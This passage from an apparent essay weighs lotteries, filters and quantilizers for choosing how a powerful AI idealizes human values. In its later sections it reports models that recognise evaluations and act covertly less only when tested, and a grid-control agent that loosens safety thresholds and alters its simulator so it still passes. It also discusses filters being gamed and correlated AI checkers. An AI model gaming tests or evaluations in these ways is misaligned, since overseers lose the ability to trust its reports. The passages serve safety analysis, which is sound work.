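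Scores may still contain some information about the proposals that pass. Wang reviews several earlier studies of this, and their results conflict. One NIH institute used temporary money from an American stimulus programme to fund 165 grants that had ranked below its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per million dollars was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cutoff. At another funder, scores were moderately correlated with later citations among 227 funded projects. Both studies cover only funded projects, so they have the problem that Lindner and Nakamura described.

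Wang's scores had the largest estimated advantage when there were the fewest places to fill, and a draw among idealization procedures would have only one winner. Scores for idealization procedures that were as informative as these reviews would be a good reason to choose by score instead of drawing lots. But idealization procedures have no track record to check such scores against.

Wang mainly studied the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, much like the Volkswagen wild card. When there were the most places to fill, papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers chosen by lot. On average, a lone supporter seemed to know little that the panel's mean score didn't already reflect. Wang did not test a lone objector separately, so the study neither supports nor undermines letting one reviewer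 block a dangerous idealization procedure.

The UK Metascience Unit is a small government team that studies how research funding works. Its report *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) says the team ran simulations and trials of partial lotteries for proposals near the funding line, and concluded that the evidence was "insufficient" to call them a highly effective tool. The unit had more success with adding reviewers, which raised the consistency of scores from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

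As Coe points out, it would be hard to find nine reviewers for every grant proposal. But it would not be hard to find nine for each of a dozen idealization procedures, so if three reviewers disagreed, it would make more sense to ask six more than to choose by lottery. More reviewers would not help, however, if they all overlooked the same danger.

### Harm from a drawn project

These studies measured acceptance, diversity, cost and average output. None of them looked for rare, severe harm from a project chosen by lottery, and the researchers who plan such studies do not seem to be considering it. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, list outcomes that a trial could measure, including four possible harms: weaker applications, questionable research practices, damage to the funder's reputation and stigma for the winners. They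 describe the list as incomplete, but all four harms concern the grant system rather than what a funded project might do to other people.

The Research on Research Institute, which helps funders run experiments, has since worked on a standard set of outcomes for lottery trials. The examples in Stafford's *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session* (2025) include the number of applications, the quality and originality of projects, diversity, efficiency and applicants' attitudes, but not severe harm. Stafford's *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* (2026) directs funders to a catalogue of lottery trials but presents no results from them.

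These priorities are sensible for grants. A mouth-ulcer gel is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and ethics committees and safety regulators deal with most of the projects that might. Rare events are also very hard to study. Stafford and colleagues note that even exceptional scientific advances, which funders care about greatly, are so rare that a trial would need a large sample and a long time to detect a difference. In their example, a competition with 100 applications and a 10 per cent success rate produces only ten funded projects to follow.

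Suppose somebody checked the 56 projects that the Explorer Grant funded in its first seven rounds and found that none had caused serious harm. Even if one project in 20 caused serious harm on average, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of finding none among 56. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand equally firmly would take about 2,900 projects without a case of serious harm. A risk of one in a thousand might be acceptable for a NZ$150,000 grant, but many people would think it far too high for a procedure that decides what a very capable AI does.

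A record of funding no dangerous projects would also be weak evidence that the screening works, because there may have been no dangerous proposals to reject. If none of the 394 Explorer Grant applications was dangerous, the record would be the same whether the reviewers could spot every dangerous proposal or none. Testing their ability would require a set of proposals already known to be dangerous and a count of how many the reviewers rejected.

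## Writing a filter for idealization procedures

When grant reviewers pass a dangerous project, an ethics committee or a regulator may still stop it. People choosing an idealization procedure would have to rely on the filter for most of that protection. They would also have to decide what counts as one candidate, which is harder than counting grant applications.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose ten of the twelve procedures on the list are versions of the long group debate, with different lengths, voting rules and membership, and the other two are full information and CEV. In an equal draw, some version of the debate has an 83 per cent chance of winning, while full information and CEV have 8 per cent each. The debate has those odds because somebody described it in more detail, not because anybody decided it deserved them.

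Duplicate options cause a similar problem in voting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52 per cent prefer, and an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, and if everyone votes only for a favourite, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent against 26 for each floor. Duplicates hurt an option in this kind of vote because they divide its support, but they help it in an equal draw because each one adds another chance of being picked.

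If the choosers first draw a family of similar procedures and then draw a version from it, the debate, full information and CEV each have a one-in-three chance. Each of the ten versions of the debate has a one-in-thirty chance, and adding an eleventh would lower only the chances of the other ten.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) studies voting rules that work in much the same way, choosing the best group of similar candidates and then the best candidate within it. Candidates form a group of "clones" if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. This definition is attractive because nobody has to say what makes two procedures alike, but several groupings of the same candidates can satisfy it.

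For example, take a committee with two camps and four procedures. One camp ranks full information first, then the thousand-year debate, then the 900-year debate, then CEV. The other ranks CEV first, then the two debates in the same order, then full information. Neither camp puts anything between the debates, so the debates are clones. But the debates and CEV also form an unbroken run in both rankings, and so do the debates and full information. The families could therefore be any of these:

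| Families | Full information | Each debate | CEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The two debates together | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| The debates with CEV | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| The debates with full information | 17% | 17% | 50% |

People who favour full information can triple their preferred procedure's chance of being chosen by getting the third row adopted instead of the fourth, and they can cite the definition in support.

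Berker and colleagues arrange such overlapping groups in a tree. A draw that gave each branch an equal chance at every split would follow the second row, which seems the fairest. But the tree depends on the voters' rankings, and a single voter could break up a family by ranking an outsider between its members. Choosers who draw lots because they have no ranking they trust would have nothing to build the tree from.

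Another approach gives each candidate less weight the more near neighbours it has, without grouping candidates into families. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, do this with the answers that people compare when they help to train a language model. Somebody has to choose a measure of distance between answers, and the method assumes that people have similar opinions of answers that are close together. That assumption is reasonable when two answers differ only in using a synonym for one adjective, but it fails for procedures like Nadia's, where just reordering the arguments reverses the result. The choosers would have to run such procedures to discover this.

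Moral philosophers have tried, without much success, to say when two theories count as the same theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Sophie, who follows whichever moral theory she thinks most likely. She gives utilitarianism a probability of 60 per cent and a rival theory 40. Then she learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism, which she thinks equally likely. Each version now has 30 per cent, so she has to follow the rival, although both versions agree about what she should do in this case.

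Two other philosophers, Gustafsson and Torpman, suggest treating theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a case in which they disagree. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that this divides theories too finely. A person could be 98 per cent confident that benefits to the worse off matter more, but be so unsure how much more that she holds 98 theories at 1 per cent each. She would then have to follow utilitarianism, to which she gives 2 per cent. The same rule would treat nearly every pair of debates in the pool as separate procedures, so the debate would again have ten tickets.

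The grouping is a judgement, and the choosers can probably do no better than to make it before they know which procedures will pass the filter. They could also ask several people to sort the list independently and see how far the odds move. The filter should examine each version separately, since passing a family as a whole might let its worst member through. If nine of the ten debates fail, the survivor would get the whole family's one-in-three chance, so the choosers should examine it very closely before the lottery, because it may share the faults of the other nine.

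### Inspecting the method

Those choosing a procedure can examine how it works before anyone runs it, and reject it if it would manipulate people, leave some people out or change people beyond recognition.

Carlsmith discusses one possible sign of manipulation, that the persuasion would have worked whatever its conclusion. If a procedure has a brilliant orator address everyone who is reflecting, and the orator could have talked them into anything, their agreement is no evidence of what they value, so the procedure fails. But people also become attached to whatever town and family they grow up in, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation. CEV extrapolates people as if they had grown up further together, which may well change them in this way, so a strict rule against such influence could reject CEV for one of its gentler features.

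It is also hard to decide who must be included. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page with Yudkowsky's later thoughts on his proposal, CEV should extrapolate every living human, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. A commenter on the page imagines people who would instead count everyone who has ever lived, or include future generations, or weight people by their present influence. Every list leaves somebody out, so the filter has to specify whose omission counts as a fault.

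A simple rule against exclusion would also reject a safeguard, the fallback version of CEV that Arbital describes for use if the ordinary version gives a horrifying result. The fallback deliberately drops any part of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power, and it may be the safer procedure for that reason.

The test for drastic change also needs a threshold. Telling Fred about one box does not change him drastically, but telling him everything might. If a procedure told him everything in small steps, and he approved each one, a filter that checked only the individual steps would pass it even if the total change was drastic.

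One procedure shows how much this kind of inspection can miss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament in which delegates for different moral views bargain over what to do. In his original version, if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. This looks very fair, since it includes everybody and gives each delegate a proper chance. Thomas Cederborg noticed what happens if 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. Say that heaven is worth 1 to the other 99 per cent, nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. If bargaining fails, their expected value is

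0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The 1 per cent can demand nearly the whole future in return for agreeing, because everyone else would be better off with nothing than with the random dictator.

The Arbital page had used Bostrom's parliament to explain how CEV could protect a minority's strong wishes. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting Cederborg's objection, and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. People who had thought about these questions for years had examined the method and approved it. The flaw also matters for the draw, because a random dictator is chosen by a lottery without a filter, and here a 1 per cent chance of the worst candidate outweighs everything good about the rest.

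### Inspecting the results

A second kind of test would have caught Cederborg's problem. The choosers run each procedure without letting the AI act on what it recommends, describe the recommendation to people as they are now, and reject the procedure if those people find the recommendation abhorrent. This test would also rule out the thousand-year debate that ends with everyone captivated by one terrible idea, because the people judging the idea would not have been through the debate.

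They may have faults of their own, however. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 per cent of humanity are selfish at heart, so that under any reasonable extrapolation they would endorse a world in which they had rights but could create and hurt artificial people. If the same 90 per cent would also like the idea of that world today, a majority vote on the results would approve it. The artificial people would object, but they would not be consulted because they do not exist yet.

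The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build a CEV mechanism, look at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. By their standards, the machine has clearly gone wrong. But if they had refused to look, they would have missed any real fault, such as one that would turn their world into paperclips.

Anyone who looks at the results may also be tempted to override the ones they dislike. Arbital suggests letting one person see the output and report only a yes or a no, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust it. This works fairly well for a single procedure, but with twelve in the pool, a person who approves only one has chosen the winner. A different person could judge each procedure without knowing about the others, though all twelve judges might still share the outlook of whoever appointed them. Arbital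 also warns that a simulated future may contain things that would damage the mind of anyone who examined it.

### Limiting the harm

The choosers could instead admit a procedure only if certain limits hold whatever values it produces. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for such limits on AI systems in general. These limits would forbid some acts however much good the system predicted they would do, just as some moral theories forbid killing one person to cure any number of headaches.

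His main argument is about probability. Suppose the choosers think there is a one-in-a-million chance that properly idealized people would want an AI to kill millions of innocent people, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that a procedure has a fault that makes it recommend this. If a procedure does recommend it, a fault is 10,000 times as likely as a moral discovery. The choosers can therefore forbid the act in advance without claiming to know much about ethics.

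The limits would stop, for example, a procedure that turns everyone into a sincere maximizer of total happiness. Barrington supposes that the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could make a million beings of another kind ten times happier. That is 100,000 times as much happiness, so an AI that maximized total happiness would replace humanity. A limit on killing prevents this even if the arithmetic is right. Barrington thinks this is safer than teaching the AI that humans have special value, because an intelligent system would draw further conclusions from a false belief. It might decide that human DNA is what matters and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have it.

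These limits have gaps. Barrington describes an AI that is forbidden to kill, so it makes people miserable enough to kill themselves. The captivating debate could also pass the filter if everybody in the resulting world stayed alive, healthy and devoted to the terrible idea. Because CEV can rewrite itself, it should pass only if the limits also apply to whatever replaces it.

The limits could also exclude something good. A ban on any risk of killing would forbid driving to the shops, so Barrington multiplies the risk by the harm and rounds the result. If the unit is one death, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, while the same chance of killing a billion people counts as 100 deaths. But when an AI acts for the whole world, tiny risks to each person can add up to many deaths. Vaccinating eight billion people with a vaccine that kills one in ten million would cause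 about 800 deaths. If the limit counts these as killings, it forbids the programme even if the vaccine would save far more people, and a procedure that recommended the programme would fail the filter. Rounding to the nearest 10,000 deaths would allow the programme, but it would also allow an act expected to kill 4,999 people.

Barrington lets the unit depend on the context, so the choosers would have to pick it. They would also need a rule for repeated risks, since an AI in charge for centuries could take a great many risks that each round to zero. He suggests allowing a system less risk once it has taken some.

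### Present values and moral learning

It is hard to write a filter that handles both the Greeks and the captivating debate correctly. A filter based on present values will reject the captivating idea, but the same kind of filter, written by the Greeks, would have rejected peace. A filter based only on the method may accept both, because in both cases people reflected for a long time and sincerely changed their minds. Idealization is meant to let people discover that some of their present values are mistaken, so a result that shocks them could be either such a discovery or a disaster.

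Having many candidates doesn't make it safe for the choosers to err towards rejection, because a filter based on present values makes the same mistake about every candidate. The Greeks' filter would have removed every procedure that led to a world without glorious battles, and the draw would then have chosen among different ways of organising the fighting. Erring towards rejection would be right if the mistakes were scattered, since losing one good procedure matters little when others remain.

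Perhaps the judges could reflect a little before they judge. An ancient Greek who had spent a year thinking about war might see the appeal of peace and still be repelled by a terrible idea that takes a thousand years to captivate people. This works only if good ideas persuade people faster than bad ones. But the case against slavery took a very long time to persuade most people, and a terrible idea might captivate them in an afternoon. A year of reflection is also an idealization procedure itself, and the choosers would have adopted it without a filter or a lottery.

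They could also ask what caused the change. Arbital describes changes that could count as moral progress, such as those that come from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to civilizations, and we can follow each step of that change. If the peaceful Greeks could explain their own change this way, the judges would have some reason to trust them.

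That probably would not settle the hard cases, because a captivating idea may itself be an argument. Nadia could also explain every step, and could have explained the opposite conclusion just as well.

A narrower test of results seems the most defensible compromise. The judges would reject a world for what happens to the people in it, such as killing, torture or the loss of any way to change course, and would ignore their own distaste for how those people live. The Greeks could then have passed the peaceful world even if they missed their battles. The drawback is that the test would also pass some captivated worlds, in which nobody is hurt and everyone could in principle change course but never wants to.

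Trial runs would give the choosers more evidence, but AI developers have found that a passed test can mislead. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on the measure used for the NIH's rankings, where chance is 0.5. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But they also found that models behaved better when they recognised a test, so the low rate may not hold in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The AI running an idealization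 procedure might also adjust its behaviour to pass a test, and so might the people it simulates. For a related reason, Arbital's design for checking CEV removes any worry about the check from the extrapolated people's minds.

### Whose bar it is

Whoever writes these tests will write them with their own values. Suppose the secular committee requires every procedure to leave all beliefs open to revision by further argument. This rule excludes any procedure that would protect the religious woman's faith from a thousand years of argument, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution against captivation. The draw among the remaining procedures may be perfectly fair, but the rule may already have removed the only procedures under which her faith could survive.

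The filter therefore moves some of the arbitrariness from choosing a procedure to choosing the standard it must meet. This still has some value, because a committee that picks a procedure outright can keep its reasons vague, whereas a written rule applies to every candidate, including the committee's favourite, and outsiders can see what it excludes.

The usual reply is that people can agree on what is unacceptable even when they disagree about what is best, much as Carlsmith's voters could all reject a rule under which everyone loses. Seeking this agreement early probably helps. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept the same experimental method, and observes that such agreement is easier before anyone knows the answer. A committee could likewise set its minimum standard before it knows which procedures will fail.

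But people also disagree about what is unacceptable. Suppose one procedure would lead to a world that farms a hundred times as many animals as today, in the same conditions. A vegan on the committee who thinks animal suffering matters as much as human suffering will regard this as worse than any war. A herder on the committee sees nothing catastrophic in it. He fears a world the vegan would welcome, in which an AI forbids anyone to keep livestock and so ends his people's way of life.

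If either of them can veto a procedure, both worlds are excluded. Some procedures may still lead to a world both could tolerate, with meat grown without animals and a few well-treated herds. If no such procedures exist, the pool is empty. If a veto requires nearly everyone's agreement, both worlds remain possible, and each of them faces a lottery that could produce what they consider a catastrophe.

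Arbital's answer to the vegan is that a small minority that cared strongly should be able to prevent people from hurting animals, because most people would gain little from it once a superintelligence could provide for them. This is a good reason for a vegan to accept CEV, which weighs how strongly people want things. It doesn't help if the lottery selects a procedure that considers only how many people want something, and the committee is setting the bar before it knows which procedure will be selected.

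The default if the members cannot agree on a bar also matters. If every candidate then enters the draw, whoever sponsors the worst one can extract concessions by threatening to block agreement, as the 1 per cent could in Bostrom's parliament. If there is no draw, that threat disappears, but a member who is happy with the status quo can hold out for whatever bar they like.

The vegan and the herder would still agree to reject human extinction or universal torture, and a filter that excluded only those outcomes would be well worth having. But it might not protect them equally, because it could remove every procedure the herder considers catastrophic and still leave a pool in which the vegan considers half the candidates catastrophic.

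## Calculating the risk of a catastrophic draw

If half the procedures in a pool are catastrophic, as the vegan might believe, a single draw has an even chance of picking one of them. A good filter should leave a much smaller share, which the choosers can calculate from three numbers. Let b be the share of listed procedures that are catastrophic, m the share of catastrophic procedures that the filter misses, and a the pass rate, the share of acceptable procedures that it lets through. The catch rate is 1 − m.

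A fraction bm of the original list is catastrophic and survives the filter, and a fraction (1 − b)a is acceptable and survives. In an equal draw among the survivors, the chance of a catastrophic draw is therefore

risk = bm / (bm + (1 − b)a)

The inputs in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real numbers for idealization procedures. Suppose 20 of the 100 procedures on a list are catastrophic, and the filter removes 90 per cent of the catastrophic procedures and passes 50 per cent of the acceptable ones. Two catastrophic procedures and 40 acceptable ones survive, so the risk of drawing a catastrophic one is 2 in 42, or 4.8 per cent. Without the filter, the risk would be 20 per cent.

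With a 99 per cent catch rate, an average of 0.2 catastrophic procedures survive, with at least one getting through about 18 per cent of the time. The risk of drawing one falls to 0.5 per cent. But a filter usually catches more bad candidates by being stricter with every candidate. If the stricter filter also cuts the pass rate for acceptable procedures to 5 per cent, only four survive alongside the average of 0.2 catastrophic ones, and the risk returns to 4.8 per cent.

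This is easier to see if we write the risk as odds:

odds of a catastrophic draw = b/(1 − b) × m/a

The filter affects only m/a, the ratio of the miss rate to the pass rate. A filter with a 10 per cent miss rate and a 50 per cent pass rate has a ratio of one to five, and so does a filter with a 1 per cent miss rate and a 5 per cent pass rate. A stricter filter helps only if it reduces the miss rate by a larger factor than the pass rate.

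A stricter rule does help in the case of the three reviewers described earlier, who each made independent errors one time in five. If they screened these 100 procedures, the risk of a catastrophic draw would be 2.8 per cent under majority voting and 0.4 per cent if all three had to agree. Requiring unanimity would pass little more than half as many acceptable procedures, but it would cut the number of catastrophic ones by a factor of 13.

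The filter would need to catch about 99.8 per cent of catastrophic procedures to get the risk below one in a thousand at a 50 per cent pass rate. It would be very hard to know that a filter was this good. One that caught all of 20 known catastrophic procedures might still miss about one in seven, because a filter with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a filter missed no more than one in 500 would require it to catch about 1,500 known catastrophic procedures without a miss.

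The risk also depends on how many procedures on the list are catastrophic. With the original filter, it would be 17 per cent if 50 of the 100 were catastrophic and 44 per cent if 80 were.

### A shared blind spot

The calculation so far has treated each catastrophic procedure that the filter misses as a separate error. The filter might instead have a flaw that lets a whole class of them through. For instance, the narrower test of results described earlier would pass a world in which everybody was captivated by one terrible idea but nobody was hurt. If all 20 catastrophic procedures led to worlds like that, all 20 would pass.

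Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw. If the filter has it, 20 catastrophic procedures join 40 acceptable ones in the pool, and the risk is one in three. If it doesn't, the risk is 4.8 per cent as before. The overall risk is

0.95 × 4.8% + 0.05 × 33.3% = 6.2%

The table gives the same calculation for the other filters.

| Catch rate | Pass rate | Catastrophic survivors | Acceptable survivors | Risk | Risk with a 5% chance of a blind spot |
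|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 2 | 40 | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.2 | 4 | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 99.8% | 50% | 0.04 | 40 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The blind spot matters more when the filter is otherwise better. It raises the risk by less than a third at a 90 per cent catch rate, but quadruples it at 99 per cent. Even an otherwise perfect filter would leave a risk of 1.7 per cent. The filter with a 5 per cent pass rate carries the highest risk because, if the blind spot exists, the lottery pool contains 20 catastrophic procedures and only four acceptable ones.

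This sum has the same form as one that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply to scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

They imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw is more likely to have made the estimate too low than too high, because almost any other figure would be higher than one so close to zero.

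The 5 per cent is invented, but it may not be pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors suggest looking separately for mistakes in an argument's theory, model and calculations. For a filter, these would be the account of what counts as a catastrophe, the simulation of what each procedure does, and the software. A 2 per cent chance of a serious fault in each would give about a 6 per cent chance of at least one. They report that hospital staff make a dose error in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, and that about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Most of the errors in the papers came from rounding or copying. Deciding what counts as a catastrophe is much harder than copying a number, so mistakes in it may be more common.

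A blind spot is dangerous because the choosers will leave it out of their estimate. They would measure the catch rate on procedures they already recognise as catastrophic, and a blind spot consists of the ones they don't. The clustering of the errors slightly lowers the risk, because when 20 catastrophic procedures get through together, only one of them can be drawn. Counting the 5 per cent chance that they all get through, the first filter misses 14.5 per cent of catastrophic procedures on average. If it missed each one independently at that rate, the risk would be 6.8 per cent rather than 6.2.

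### Adding a second filter

One remedy is to screen the survivors again. Suppose a second filter also catches 90 per cent of catastrophic procedures and passes 50 per cent of acceptable ones, and its errors are independent of the first filter's. Of the two catastrophic and 40 acceptable procedures that survived the first filter, an average of 0.2 and 20 would survive the second. The risk of drawing a catastrophic one would fall from 4.8 to 1.0 per cent.

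But any catastrophic procedures that reach the second filter have already passed the first, and these may be unusually deceptive. If the second filter catches half of them instead of nine-tenths, and still rejects half the acceptable ones, one catastrophic procedure and 20 acceptable ones remain. The risk is the same as before the second filter, and the pool is half the size. If the second filter misses all the catastrophic procedures that the first missed, it can increase the risk, because it removes acceptable procedures and no catastrophic ones.

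Nobody could read a thousand years of simulated debate, so the choosers would probably leave some of the checking to AI models, perhaps from several companies. Research suggests that these models' errors are far from independent. On one set of test questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem because people rely more on AI checkers as mistakes become harder for humans to spot.

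Models also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A panel that includes people may therefore be more useful than a larger panel of models, although human reviewers from similar backgrounds could also share a blind spot.

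How the choosers combine the verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it, often because they had all picked the same tempting wrong answer.

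A filter could avoid this by letting any one of the 15 models reject a procedure. It would catch many more unacceptable procedures, but it would also reject more acceptable ones. If each model wrongly rejected an acceptable procedure 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 21 per cent of acceptable procedures would pass all 15.

It would make more sense to choose a second filter that works differently from the first, such as one that tests a procedure's results after the first has tested its method. The choosers should then judge the second filter by how many of the first one's misses it catches, because it could have an excellent overall catch rate and still catch none of them.

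### One draw against twenty

Suppose a funder draws 20 projects from the pool of 42, two of which are bad. It will fund 0.95 bad projects per round on average, with a 73 per cent chance of funding at least one. But it can't fund more than two, so at least 18 of the 20 grants will go to acceptable projects, a result the funder could tolerate for years.

Drawing one idealization procedure from the same pool carries the same average loss, because the chance of selecting a catastrophic candidate is 4.8 per cent per draw in both cases. But the funder will probably lose a little, while a single draw has a 4.8 per cent chance of losing nearly everything and otherwise loses nothing. The funder can also raise its screening standard after a disappointing round, whereas a catastrophic draw may leave nobody able to do so.

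This doesn't tell us how low the risk ought to be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that even a low probability of very large harm deserves serious attention. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned NASA before the fatal launch. The paper accepts that nobody has statistics for the AI case, but points out that the engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgements. It also raises the objection that such a principle could forbid almost anything if somebody claimed the harm would be big enough.

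That objection has some force against a one-in-a-billion risk that nobody can check, but much less against a risk of 4.8 per cent. Nobody would call it fanatical to ground an airline if one in 21 of its flights crashed. Still, the choosers might accept a 4.8 per cent risk if all their other options were worse, so the draw has to be compared with those options.

### Drawing or choosing the safest

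The most natural alternative to a lottery is to choose the procedure that looks safest among those that pass the filter. Suppose three pass, and the choosers estimate their risks of catastrophe at 1, 4 and 10 per cent. By those estimates, a draw with equal odds has a 5 per cent risk, the average of the three, which is five times the risk of choosing the safest. This is the earlier theorem about a chooser who knows the probabilities, applied to safety.

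One reply is that the procedure with the best score may be the one that best exploits the test. Suppose ten procedures pass, with estimated risks that average 5 per cent, the lowest being 1 per cent. The estimates are normally accurate, but one of the ten may be certain to be catastrophic and still produce such reassuring simulations that it gets the best score. If so, choosing the top scorer always selects that procedure, while a draw selects it only one time in ten.

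If the chance of an impostor is 10 per cent, choosing the top scorer has a risk of about 10.9 per cent and the draw about 6 per cent. The draw is safer whenever the chance of an impostor is above about 4.5 per cent.

This doesn't yet show that the choosers should draw lots, because choosers who know all this could take the runner-up instead. If the runner-up's estimated risk is 2 per cent, the choosers' risk is at most 2 per cent with or without an impostor, well below the risk of a draw. Taking the runner-up fails only if somebody can anticipate it. A government that wanted to slip in a catastrophic procedure, and knew that the runner-up would win, could design one to come second. When the choosers draw lots, no rank guarantees a win, so the most such a government can do is get its candidate past the filter, perhaps along with several copies.

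*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* describes its worst-case reasoning as a game in which the funder commits to its selection odds and an adversary then picks the ranking under which those odds perform worst. In grant competitions the adversary is assumed only as a precaution, but there might be a real one in a contest between rival governments or one in which an AI helps write the candidate procedures.

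In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formally support the worry about top scores. In their model, a designer gives an AI agent a proxy reward, an imperfect numerical version of what the designer wants, and the agent finds the plan that scores highest. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences.

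Their example is an agent that runs an electricity grid's software and scores higher for having fewer outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who noticed either trick could forbid it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They also prove that optimizing less hard can do better than doing nothing, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

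Under the same conditions, Marklund and colleagues consider random behaviour safe because it accomplishes nothing, much as a robot with random controls falls over. This gives little support for drawing lots among idealization procedures, because a very capable AI would carry out the winner's results competently. That is closer to another case in their model, in which a highly capable agent pursues a randomly chosen goal, and that case normally ends in catastrophe. Idealization procedures are much better than random goals because they start from what people value, but the finding about random goals is still a reason to fear that well over 20 per cent of the procedures on the list would lead to catastrophe.

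Picking the best of 42 finished procedures is also a much weaker search than an agent's search through every possible plan. With so few candidates, there may be none that exploits the test. The more candidates the choosers generate and score, the more likely they are to include one that does.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an AI that uses a score without relying on it completely. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to the base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, suggests using the actions a human might take as the base. An AI asked to reduce cancer might find that its highest-scoring plan is to spread another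 fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. People would almost never do that, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to do it either.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing from the base distribution. The proof also applies to a filter followed by an equal draw, where q is the fraction that passes the filter. An unfiltered draw gives each of the 100 procedures a 1 per cent chance. If 42 pass, each of those has a 1 in 42 chance, or 2.4 per cent, and the rest have none. No procedure's chance has grown by more than a factor of 1/0.42, or about 2.4. The expected harm is the sum of each procedure's harm times its chance, so it can't have grown by more than that factor either.

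If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the expected loss equals the risk of catastrophe, which is 20 per cent for the unfiltered draw. Filtering can raise that risk to at most 48 per cent, or 2.4 times as high, if all 20 catastrophic procedures are among the 42 that pass.

A limit of 48 per cent is high, but it holds even if the choosers are completely wrong about the filter. Choosing the top scorer amounts to passing one procedure in 100, so the factor is 100 and the risk could be anything up to certainty. The same arithmetic is another argument against a very strict bar. If a second filter removed half the pool and left 21 procedures, the limit would rise to 95 per cent, and with 20 or fewer there would be no limit. The stricter filter may well be safer on average, but if the choosers are wrong about it, the risk could be higher than with the first filter alone.

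Quantilizers look better in Taylor's setting because the base is safer. If one human action in 10,000 were disastrous, picking at random from the best tenth would carry at most a one in 1,000 risk of disaster. There is no comparable set of ordinary idealization procedures that people have used safely. The base would be whatever list the choosers had drawn up. If half of that list were catastrophic and 42 per cent of it passed the screening, the procedures that passed could all be catastrophic. MIRI itself warned that a quantilizer's safety depends strongly on the base.

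As *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains, the guarantee also holds only if whatever the score leaves out may make an action much worse than it looks, but only slightly better. Otherwise, a base distribution might be acceptable on average only because great benefits offset great harms, and selection could keep the harms and lose the benefits. The post *when to use quantilization* doubts that the condition holds for a fully general AI, whose actions could have astronomical effects in both directions. The condition may fail for the overall value of the future, but it holds for a simple count of catastrophes, because the probability of a catastrophe cannot fall below zero.

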